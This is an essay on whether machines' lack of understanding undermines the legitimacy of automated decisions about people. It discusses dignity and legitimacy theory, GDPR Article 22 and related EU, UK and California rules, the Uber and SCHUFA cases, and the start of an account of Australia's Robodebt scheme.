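# Whether machine understanding matters to the legitimacy of consequential decisions about people

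## What it would mean for a machine to understand the person it decides about

An automated decision system is a computer system that makes, or helps make, decisions about people. Governments use such systems to assess benefit claims and immigration cases, courts use them to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and employers, lenders and universities use them to sort applicants. Many of these decisions are consequential, meaning they change a person's rights, liberty, income, work or health care. A common objection is that a machine cannot understand the person it judges, and that judging people without understanding them offends their dignity even when the judgment is right. As Berry recounts in *Judging Computation* (2024), Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who built the early chatbot ELIZA, granted in 1976 that computers might sometimes reach "correct" decisions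 in law and psychiatry, but held that they would always do so on grounds that "no human being should be willing to accept".

Suppose a woman applies for help with her rent under a scheme that excludes anyone whose savings exceed a fixed limit. Her savings are slightly over because she has set money aside for her husband's funeral. The law makes no exception for funeral money, and officials have no discretion to make one. Software compares her bank balance with the limit and refuses the claim within seconds. A caseworker would have had to refuse it too, and nobody at the agency thinks the software understood her. The decision is correct, so she cannot complain of an error, but she might have other complaints, only some of which concern understanding: that nothing in the process registered what the money was for, that she had nobody to tell, that a company she has never heard of wrote the program,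 or that the savings rule is harsh.

### Understanding the person and understanding the machine

Arguments about automated decisions often conflate machine understanding with explainability. Machine understanding, or comprehension, is the system's grasp of the person, the facts, the reasons and the stakes in the case it decides. Explainability is how far people can find out why a system produced its output.

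Complaints about "black boxes" concern explainability. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) attributes the opacity of AI systems to the complexity of their statistics and the secrecy of the firms that own them. He argues that when people cannot tell why a system acted, even its accurate decisions look arbitrary. He suggests remedies including short letters that give reasons in plain language and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. An agency could provide all of this with software that understands nothing. The program in the rent case, for example, can be fully explained in one sentence.

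A judge may also understand a defendant's situation very well but be unable to reconstruct how she weighed it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg's point that institutions require human decision-makers to give reasons because people are inscrutable and prone to error, and that nobody expects those reasons to report their thought processes accurately. So making a system transparent does not make it understand the people it assesses, and one that understood them better would not necessarily be easier to explain.

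### Three senses of machine understanding

Machine understanding covers at least three different achievements. The least demanding is using information about the case correctly, which means having the right facts about the right person and applying the right rule to them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a system that failed at this, an automated assessment for state-provided caregivers that included a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. The software had no field for the amputation. In general, people can submit to such systems only the evidence that fits a field somebody created in advance. A human reader who learned of the amputation could have corrected the assessment at once.

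People disagree about whether a decision about someone should rest on information about that person or about others. Orwat (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, points out that when engineers say they are predicting something about an individual, they are usually assigning that person to a category, often one built entirely from data about other people. An individualised judgment instead takes account of the person's own circumstances and not only how similar people have behaved. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, holds that people deserve such a judgment when the stakes are high, and adds that probability provides no information about any individual case. That last claim is too strong, because what happened to similar people is evidence about a new case, though facts about the person may override it. Humans generalise too, and Orwat applies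 the same criticism to officials who use age as a stand-in for ability.

Responding to reasons as reasons is more demanding. A normative reason is a consideration that justifies a decision, as distinct from a cause or correlation that explains or predicts it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. His choices can be perfectly consistent and still arbitrary, because shoe colour has no bearing on winning races. In an extension of their example, keen runners happen to favour one colour, so shoe colour predicts race times and gives the coach a usable indicator. A runner he dropped could still fairly say that her shoes are no reason to leave her out.

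In the rent case, savings matter because the scheme exists to direct money to people who have least. Someone who responded to that reason would notice that counting money needed for a funeral next week fits that purpose poorly, and might tell whoever can amend the rule, even while refusing the claim as the law requires. The program has a balance and a limit, but no representation of the limit's purpose. Philosophers who doubt that machines can do better tend to point to this lack. Purves and colleagues, whom Susienka quotes, list "the ability to perceive certain facts as moral considerations" among the capacities that can make moral judgment possible, and deny that robots could have any of them even in principle. Whether language models respond to reasons or only produce text that reads as though they did is still disputed.

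The remaining sense of understanding is appreciating what the outcome means to the person. Bailey (2022), in *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, describes empathy as emotionally charged imaginative perspective-taking and argues that it is the only source of "humane understanding", the direct apprehension of how another person's emotions make sense. Software might predict very accurately that a refusal would distress the widow. On Bailey's account, it would still lack humane understanding unless it could also take up the widow's perspective with feeling and see from there why distress is a fitting response. This is a demanding standard that many human officials do not meet in their routine work.

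### Legitimacy, accuracy and acceptance

Legitimacy concerns whether a decision-maker is entitled to make a decision, and therefore whether the person affected has reason to accept the decision-maker's authority even when the result is unwelcome. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, treat it as a relation between the people who wield power through an automated system and the people subject to that power. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they distinguish who exercises power, how they exercise it, and for what ends. Legitimacy concerns who exercises power, and is the reason Magistrate Smith may set bail and Joe may not. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency are about how power is exercised.

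The argument for this distinction starts with an everyday example. Even if you would manage a friend's money far better than your friend does, with good motives and a sound procedure, you would have no right to take over the account. If you did, your friend would have what Stone and Mittelstadt call a "residual moral complaint", however well you invested. Conversely, the government of apartheid South Africa was illegitimate, but there was still an overriding reason to let it enforce its law against murder.

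Other writers define legitimacy more broadly. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) includes responsiveness and answerability, so a system that classifies benefit claims correctly can still lack legitimacy if claimants have no meaningful way to challenge the rule. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan hold that anyone who makes high-stakes decisions owes the people subject to them some justification for the scheme, as a matter of respect. Stone and Mittelstadt treat these requirements as constraints on how power is used, and hold that meeting them does not give anyone a right to that power.

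The disagreement matters because machine understanding seems to concern how power is used rather than whether its holder is entitled to it. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that the two questions can be connected, because some grants of power carry conditions on its use, and a holder who breaks them acts outside the grant and so illegitimately. If power over people were granted on condition that whoever exercises it understands them, a decision made without understanding would be illegitimate in the strict sense. This argument requires someone to show that the condition exists.

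Acceptance is a separate matter: whether people in fact regard a decision as fair or legitimate. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call this legitimacy. Abiri does so explicitly, defining it as a widespread belief among the governed that those in power exercise it rightfully. Such beliefs matter in practice because people resist or abandon institutions they distrust, but the beliefs can be wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt recall that Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They expect the public to misjudge automated systems in particular, because daily use makes the systems familiar, computation makes them seem objective, and trade secrecy hides the details. A survey in which most claimants approve of the rent software would be evidence about their attitudes, but it wouldn't settle whether the agency may use the software.

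### Dignity and respect

Dignity, in this objection, means the equal standing of every person, which forbids treating anyone merely as an object or an instrument. The idea comes from Immanuel Kant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) explains that Kant condemned treating people as though their usefulness were their only value, though he did not condemn all use of other people, which nobody could avoid. He contrasted dignity with price, which depends on what someone else would give for a thing.

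Under the "object formula", a test in German constitutional law, the state violates a person's dignity when it makes them a mere object of its action. Orwat reports that the Federal Constitutional Court applied the test in 1969, holding that the state may not compulsorily register and catalogue people in their entire personality, as if taking an inventory of things. He also cites a commentator, Höfling, who would ask in each case whether other mechanisms secure the person's status as a subject despite the objectification. On that approach, a claimant's dignity could depend more on the protections around the software than on the software itself.

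The other idea the objection relies on comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who in 1977 distinguished appraisal respect from recognition respect. Appraisal respect is thinking well of someone's character or conduct. Recognition respect is giving appropriate weight to some fact about a thing when deliberating, and limiting one's conduct accordingly. When the fact is that someone is a person, everyone is owed recognition respect regardless of merit, so the widow is owed it whether or not she is admirable.

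According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the one who respects is typically a conscious, rational being, but laws and institutions can also express respect, as a ban on torture does. An agency might conceivably show recognition respect through the way it designs, checks and answers for its software, so the software itself may not have to do the respecting. Susienka rejects this for the gravest cases. In her view, putting everyone before the same machine would treat them alike but still leave each of them without recognition by another human being.

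Some critics would rather stop using the word "dignity" altogether. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, note that the EU's AI Act uses the word six times and never defines it. The word can mean rank, good manners, merit or an inviolable worth that every human has, and people have invoked it both for and against robots that care for the elderly. If dignity is inviolable, no machine can damage it, so the complaint must be that somebody treated a person as if she had none. Rueda and colleagues argue that the word often stands for a more definite concern, such as equality, autonomy or the absence of human contact, and that it would be better to name that concern.

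Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, reply that people who use the word should specify which sense they mean, and whether they are discussing what designers intend or what users experience. They compare dignity to socioeconomic status, which includes income but cannot be replaced by it. Green, in *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?* (2025), defends the word on practical grounds, as a political foundation for human rights that helps prevent atrocities. Both replies give reasons to keep the word, but neither makes it decisive on its own. Saying that the rent decision offended the widow's dignity settles nothing until we add which fact about her the agency ignored and who should have attended to it.

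### The objection as an argument

With the terms in place, the objection reads as follows.

1. A consequential decision about a person is legitimate only if the decision-maker understands that person.
2. Machines do not understand the people they decide about.
3. So the consequential decisions that machines make are not legitimate.

The conclusion follows only if "understand" means the same thing in both premises, and it is hard to find one meaning that makes both secure. If it means using information correctly, the requirement is plausible, but machines often meet it, as the rent software did. If it means appreciating what the outcome means to the person, machines plausibly fall short, but it is much harder to believe that legitimacy depends on this. A caseworker with eighty files to clear may not pause over what each refusal means to the applicant, and few people would conclude that her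 refusals lack authority. The argument is strongest if understanding means responding to reasons, because an official with discretion has to see what a rule is for, and how far machines can do this is an open question.

Critics of the first premise can also point to existing institutions. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that hiring, lending and admissions decisions rarely rest on one person's judgment. Bureaucracies make them, using formal rules and divided roles to limit the influence of any individual's outlook, and protect people through procedures that call for relevant information, stated reasons and a chance to object. But Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also think bureaucracy can be dehumanising, and that automation may make it worse by removing the official who could have listened. The theories of legitimacy that Stone and Mittelstadt examine also give the premise little support.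 Stone and Mittelstadt consider consent, justification by reasons that no reasonable person would reject, and democratic authorisation through equal influence. As they describe these theories, none requires the power-holder to understand the people subject to that power. Consent does require understanding, but by those people, who must know enough about a system to consent to it.

Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) defend the second premise in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, arguing that current chatbots imitate human speech but lack the moral and rational capacities that respect between persons requires. They are writing about people who converse with chatbots as if with fellow moral agents, which is a different situation from that of a claimant who receives a refusal letter. Claims about current systems also may not hold for later ones. Someone who objects to machine decisions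 only because machines do not yet understand would have to drop the objection if machines came to understand.

For that reason, a defender may keep the conclusion without relying on understanding. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) appeals to authority instead. It argues that an algorithmic system cannot bear responsibility, however good its outputs, so the chain of authorisation must end in a human being when a decision involves fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. It also rejects the reply that the decision belongs to the people who wrote the rules, because writing the rules does not make the decision theirs in circumstances the rules did not foresee. That answer is persuasive when a case falls outside what the legislators imagined, but less so when the rule is a fixed savings limit, which specifies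 exactly what is to happen. Susienka argues that a human being must bear the moral weight of a grave decision even if the machine always gets it right. Such objections about authority or responsibility would still apply however much machines came to understand.

Real cases usually mix these grounds. To separate them, it helps to ask what the decision-maker failed to understand, whether better understanding would have prevented the wrong, and what complaint would remain even with that understanding. In the widow's case, the software didn't understand what her savings were for or what losing the rent money would mean that month. A system that understood both would still have had to refuse her, though it might have written a kinder letter. She could still complain that she had nobody to tell about her situation and that the legislature set a savings limit with no exception for funeral costs.

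## Article 22 of the GDPR and the right to have a human review a decision

In the European Union, a claimant who has nobody to tell about her circumstances may have a legal remedy. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those in which no human is meaningfully involved. Where the law allows such decisions, it usually entitles the person to human review by someone with the authority and means to change the decision. The article's history and wording give only weak support to the reading that it writes the objection about machine understanding into law, even though it restricts machine decisions and not human ones.

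### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The rule began in France. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's files on each citizen through a single identity number. The outcry led to a data protection law in January 1978. Article 2 of that law barred courts from relying at all on an automated profile of someone's personality in rulings that involved judging that person's behaviour. Officials and companies could use such profiles, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Article 3 let people learn and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

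The European Commission carried the limit on officials and companies into its 1990 draft of a data protection directive, but left out the stricter rule for courts. In the accompanying memorandum, it described the purpose as protecting people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It feared that people whom powerful institutions judged only by their "data shadow" would lose the capacity to influence what those institutions did. In a revised draft in 1992, the Commission added that a human decision-maker may give software output too much weight and abdicate responsibility, because the output has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character". It wrote that computers could assist, but "human judgement must have its place".

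Neither worry depends on the machine being wrong about the person. The phrase "data shadow" comes closest to the objection about machine understanding, since a shadow leaves out most of what casts it. But an institution with a complete and accurate data shadow could still decide without hearing from the person, which was the Commission's complaint. Its 1992 worry was about people who understand too little about the machine.

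Article 15 of the directive, which became law in 1995, gave everyone a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or significant effects based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as work performance, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Article 12 added a right to know the logic involved.

While the EU was replacing the directive with the GDPR, the European Parliament voted in 2014 to extend the rule to decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and to require a human assessment that included an explanation. The final text of 2016 dropped "predominantly" and moved the explanation to recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. The operative text no longer requires the processing to evaluate personal aspects, so on its face Article 22 covers even a program that only compares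 a bank balance with a limit.

### What the article requires, step by step

Suppose the agency that refused the widow's rent claim is in an EU country. The first requirement of Article 22 is that there be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but recital 71 gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting without human intervention. Refusing a benefit claim plainly qualifies.

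The decision must also rest "solely" on automated processing. The widow's case meets this condition because no caseworker saw the claim. If a caseworker had considered the file and refused the claim herself, Article 22 would not apply, even if she had understood the widow no better than the software did.

The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, published guidelines that count denial of a statutory benefit, such as housing benefit, as a legal effect. Similarly significant effects include losing access to credit, a job, health services or a university place. The criteria in the guidelines include how far a decision changes someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the impact lasts, and whether it excludes the person or discriminates.

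A decision that meets all of these conditions is unlawful unless an exception applies. The Working Party read the "right not to be subject to" such a decision as a prohibition that applies even if the person does not object, and the Court of Justice of the EU later agreed. The wording had left room to argue that people must object first. The exceptions are that the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A decision that uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, also requires explicit consent or a substantial public interest grounded in law.

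An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally rely on legal authorisation instead. In that case, Article 22 requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards but does not list them. Recital 71 includes human intervention among the safeguards people should have, but the widow's access to a human being would still depend largely on her national law.

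If her country grants all the usual safeguards, she can explain her savings to an official, who has to consider what she says. Article 22 would then resolve her complaint that she had nobody to tell, but the official must still refuse the claim because the savings rule would not change.

No step in the test depends on what the machine comprehends. A spreadsheet formula and a language model that could discuss a widow's grief with her are treated the same if either decides alone. Nothing in the article loosens the restriction as machines improve, although one would expect it to if comprehension were the point. The drafters may still have used the presence of a human as a rough stand-in for comprehension, and the Commission's 1992 remark about human judgement is some evidence that they did.

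### What makes human involvement meaningful

Under the Working Party's guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee nominally approve each decision. If the employee routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. When someone asks for a review afterwards, the reviewer must also consider any further information that person supplies.

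California's privacy regulator has since written the most exact definition of human involvement. Under its regulations on automated decision-making technology, finalised in 2025, human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret and use the system's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

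These conditions are demanding in practice. If software gives a job applicant 62 out of 100, a reviewer can interpret the score only if she knows what the software measured, how often it is wrong and what it had no way to record. To analyse the case, she also needs the application and enough time to read it. Finally, she needs real authority to depart from the score. She has less than her job description suggests if her manager questions every decision that departs from the score and none that follow it.

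The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied such a standard in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers against the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud and said that a team of employees had examined the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court described the human involvement as little more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the judges also held that a company cannot cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions. When Uber did not comply, a court ordered it that October to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

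The law therefore requires understanding from the human reviewer rather than the machine. She must understand the system, which is a matter of explainability, and the facts about the person. She does not have to appreciate what the outcome means to that person, which is the kind of understanding Bailey has in mind. A legal definition of the reviewer's job also does not ensure that she does it well, and experiments and insurance practice give reasons to doubt that reviewers often do. The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a right to a human decision at all.

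### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Human involvement is harder to assess when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, predicts how likely a person is to repay a loan from the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase incorrect entries. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

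That argument exposed a gap in the law. If the lender alone made the decision, a clerk's involvement might take it outside Article 22, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it had never seen how the score was calculated. SCHUFA could explain the score but would have no duty to, because it only prepared the decision. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22.

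In case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be a solely automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the score was poor. The judges reasoned that a narrower reading of Article 22 would let companies escape its safeguards by having one company calculate the score and another act on it.

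The ruling achieves part of what Parliament had tried and failed to obtain with the word "predominantly". Having a clerk at the end of the process no longer guarantees that Article 22 does not apply. It is still unclear how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the rule applies, and a bank that treats the score as one factor among several can argue that its decisions fall outside the rule.

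OQ's credit score was not an individualised judgment, but the Court of Justice did not fault it for that. A lender that knew much more about OQ might have reached a fairer result, but Article 22 would still have applied if a machine alone had produced it.

The second case, C-203/22, concerned what companies must tell people about such scores. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people who face decisions of this kind to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Austrian authorities found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough information, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so. CK challenged that refusal in court.

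Legal scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it does not, because the only explicit mention of explaining an individual decision is in recital 71, which is non-binding. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Article 15 gives people the right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data to reach the decision.

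The judges said the explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation is not enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have altered the outcome. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. A national law cannot automatically put trade secrets ahead of the person's right to an explanation.

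CK might learn from such an explanation that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years longer. This would help her spot an error or plan, but it wouldn't tell her why a short time at her address should count against her when she wants a €10 phone contract. A company can meet the duty in this case by reporting which factors changed the score, even if they reflect only a correlation and there is no normative reason to count them.

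### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority enforced Article 22 on a much larger scale when it fined Uber €824,990,000. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French data protection authority, traces the case to a collective complaint that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed in 2020 and extended in 2021. The complaint represented 171 French drivers and went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

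Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the software flagged drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. A flag led to a temporary suspension. Low ratings could also lead to suspension, and the Dutch regulator said persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal.

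According to the CNIL's summary, the authority classed these deactivations as solely automated decisions because no human intervened at any point. The deactivations had significant effects because a driver with a blocked account cannot work or earn through the platform. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* also lists a breach of Article 13, because Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions, and reports that Uber has since ended the violations.

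Uber disputes the decision and the size of the fine. It told Sterling that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not close such accounts permanently without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation of any kind. It also pointed out that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, instead reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. The difference matters because the Dutch authority found that permanent removals were automated too.

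Whether a brief suspension meets Article 22's threshold is open to interpretation. Uber can point out that the Working Party's guidelines treat the duration of an impact as relevant, and the authority can answer that even a few days without income is serious for someone who lives on fares. The figure of 126 drivers helps Uber less. It leaves out temporary suspensions, and although it bears on whether the fine is proportionate, a small number of affected drivers would not make the decisions lawful.

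Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. The legal maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed, and on 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that no court had yet given a final ruling.

The authority's published findings do not depend on any suspension having been mistaken, though a system that better understood drivers' situations would less often mistake a detour around a closed road for fraud. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, objected that a computer had acted alone, and said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". On that view, a driver whom the software rightly suspected of fraud had the same claim to human review as one who had only avoided roadworks. The rightly suspected driver would still have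 wanted a warning and a chance to answer the accusation before he lost his income.

### Whether explanation or justification is what people are owed

The finding that Uber failed to inform its drivers raises the broader question of why people who hold power over others owe them explanations at all. Seth Lazar, whose account of power Stone and Mittelstadt draw on, answers it in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024). He starts by observing that companies and states use computational systems to exercise power, sometimes in ways that were previously impossible. He argues that such power is permissible only if the right people exercise it, by proper procedures and for good ends.

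Lazar adds a publicity requirement. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out for themselves that these conditions hold. Otherwise, the public has to take an agency's word that it has stayed within its legal powers. So those who hold power must be able to explain how they reach decisions, including how the software they rely on contributes. On this account, they owe that duty to the whole political community, so a suspended driver who has no interest in the reasons can't waive it for everyone else.

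The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a similar duty in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), but bases it on the individual's interests. She argues that people need explanations so they can plan around an institution's rules and contest its mistakes. The Court of Justice's ruling for CK fits Vredenburgh's argument better than Lazar's, because it gives one customer information about one score and does little to help the public judge the scoring company.

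Some critics reply that people should ask for a justification rather than an explanation. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, who study the accountability of algorithms, distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system reached its output, from a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the output good or right by some standard outside the system. The legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri (2021) argues that the GDPR should require a company to justify an automated decision by showing that it was lawful, fair and necessary, which a description of the algorithm does not show. The coach who picks runners by shoe colour could explain his method completely and still be unable to justify it.

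I think this is right about what people ultimately want, though it does not make explanation dispensable.

A company can offer an attractive justification that has nothing to do with how its software works, and outsiders can catch this only if they can find out what the software did. Sometimes testing its outputs is enough. A regulator could submit thousands of invented credit applications and check whether the refusals follow the stated policy, without seeing inside the model. Lazar's publicity requirement would then require less technical transparency than it first seems to, but still enough to check the stated reasons against the real ones.

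Neither side of this dispute requires the machine to understand anybody. Uber's managers can explain why a driver with low ratings should lose his account, and answer for that policy, even if the software that applies it understands nothing about ratings or drivers.

### The British, Californian and AI Act versions

Britain kept a copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it in February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Where the old article generally prohibited significant decisions made by machine alone, the new ones generally allow them if the organisation has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A prohibition close to the old one still applies to decisions that use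 sensitive data, such as health records.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The EU rule requires an organisation to involve a human before the decision takes effect unless an exception applies, whereas the British rule allows it to wait until the affected person asks for a review afterwards. A platform that suspended drivers automatically might therefore comply in Britain if it offered a genuine review, although the drivers would lose income while they waited for it.

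California's regulations generally let people opt out when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. The business must also give notice before using the technology and explain its logic on request. Businesses already using such technology have until January 2027 to comply. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision, and there are further exceptions for some hiring, admissions and work-allocation systems. The rules apply to businesses, so they would not help someone whose claim was refused by a state benefits agency.

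They also create an odd incentive, because a business whose employee satisfies the three conditions for human involvement falls outside the rules and owes no notice or explanation under them, however much the employee relied on the software. SCHUFA's argument that somebody else makes the final decision would be more likely to succeed in California than it now is in the EU.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is less exposed to this problem because it does not depend on whether a decision is solely automated. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, to design them so people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output,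 which the Commission had already raised as a concern in 1992.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. OQ could have used such a right against her bank even if a clerk had made the final choice. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it is mostly useful when a human is involved in the decision and Article 22 does not apply.

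All these laws regulate what people know about the machine and what they can do about its output. An AI system that understood claimants better than any official would be subject to the same duties as a crude one.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (19 November 2025), part of a package of changes to EU digital law known as the Digital Omnibus, would rewrite the first two paragraphs of Article 22. They would begin with what organisations may do, rather than with a person's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. A decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, only where that decision" meets one of the three existing conditions: contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent.

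The bigger change is that a decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". According to an accompanying recital, an organisation may automate a decision that a human could have made, but should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's summary, presents the new clause as a clarification. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, from a network of European digital rights groups, calls it an attempt to weaken a key safeguard. EDRi has the stronger argument on this point. The Working Party's guidelines hold that automation is not necessary if effective and less intrusive means exist, and a human decision will often be such a means. Under the new clause, showing that a human could have made the decision would no longer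 prove that automation was unnecessary. The right to human intervention on request, in Article 22(3), would remain.

The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, resisted part of the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that a draft compromise had removed the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council's May draft did amend the article, but it restored the opening words about a person's right and spelled out the safeguards of human intervention, a hearing and contestation. Its recital appears to keep the statement that an organisation is not prevented from automating a decision just because a human could make it.

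The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position. On 25 October, Rijo reported that Parliament had not done so and that the proposal had drawn more than 1,000 amendments (*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). As of December 2026, the proposal is not law, and Article 22 still applies in its original wording.

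If the Commission's version were adopted, a platform like Uber could argue that automatic suspensions were necessary to perform its contracts with drivers, even though its staff could have checked each case first. It would still have to give any driver who asked a human review, but the driver would already have lost fares by then.

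## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used an automated system to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received social security benefits, many of whom owed nothing. In the Netherlands, over a longer period, the tax administration ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits, often a full year's worth, because of small gaps in their paperwork. Critics of automated government often cite the two affairs together, but the two governments used computers differently. Australia's software calculated the debts, while the Dutch software helped choose which families to investigate, and officials then ordered the repayments and judges upheld them.

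### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Murphy (2021), the Federal Court judge who approved the first class action settlement over the scheme, explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that recipients report their earnings fortnightly to Centrelink, which pays benefits, and that someone with irregular work may be entitled to a different amount each time. Employers, however, tell the tax office what they paid each employee over a whole year, or over a period of employment that may last for months.

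*Operation Myrtleford* (National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026) describes how Robodebt used tax records to check the income people reported each fortnight. The software divided a person's annual income evenly among the fortnights of the year and compared each share with what the person had reported for that fortnight. If the averaged figure was higher, Centrelink asked the person to show that she had not under-reported. If she did not, the department treated the averaged figure as her real income and demanded repayment of the benefit she would not have received at that income.

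In a simplified example, a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Her income for the year is A$13,000, so averaging assigns A$500 to every fortnight. Suppose that recipients may earn A$150 a fortnight before their benefit falls, and that it falls by 50 cents for each dollar above that. The software subtracts the A$150 allowance from A$500 and halves the remaining A$350, which gives an overpayment of A$175 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this comes to a debt of A$2,275, although she owes nothing. With the 10% penalty that the department routinely added, the demand would be for A$2,502.50.

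Suppose another woman earned a steady A$500 a fortnight all year, was on benefits for the same 13 fortnights and reported no income. She really would owe A$2,275. The tax office has the same annual figure for both women, so nobody could tell from it which of them had been honest. Finding out would take payslips, bank statements or a call to the employer.

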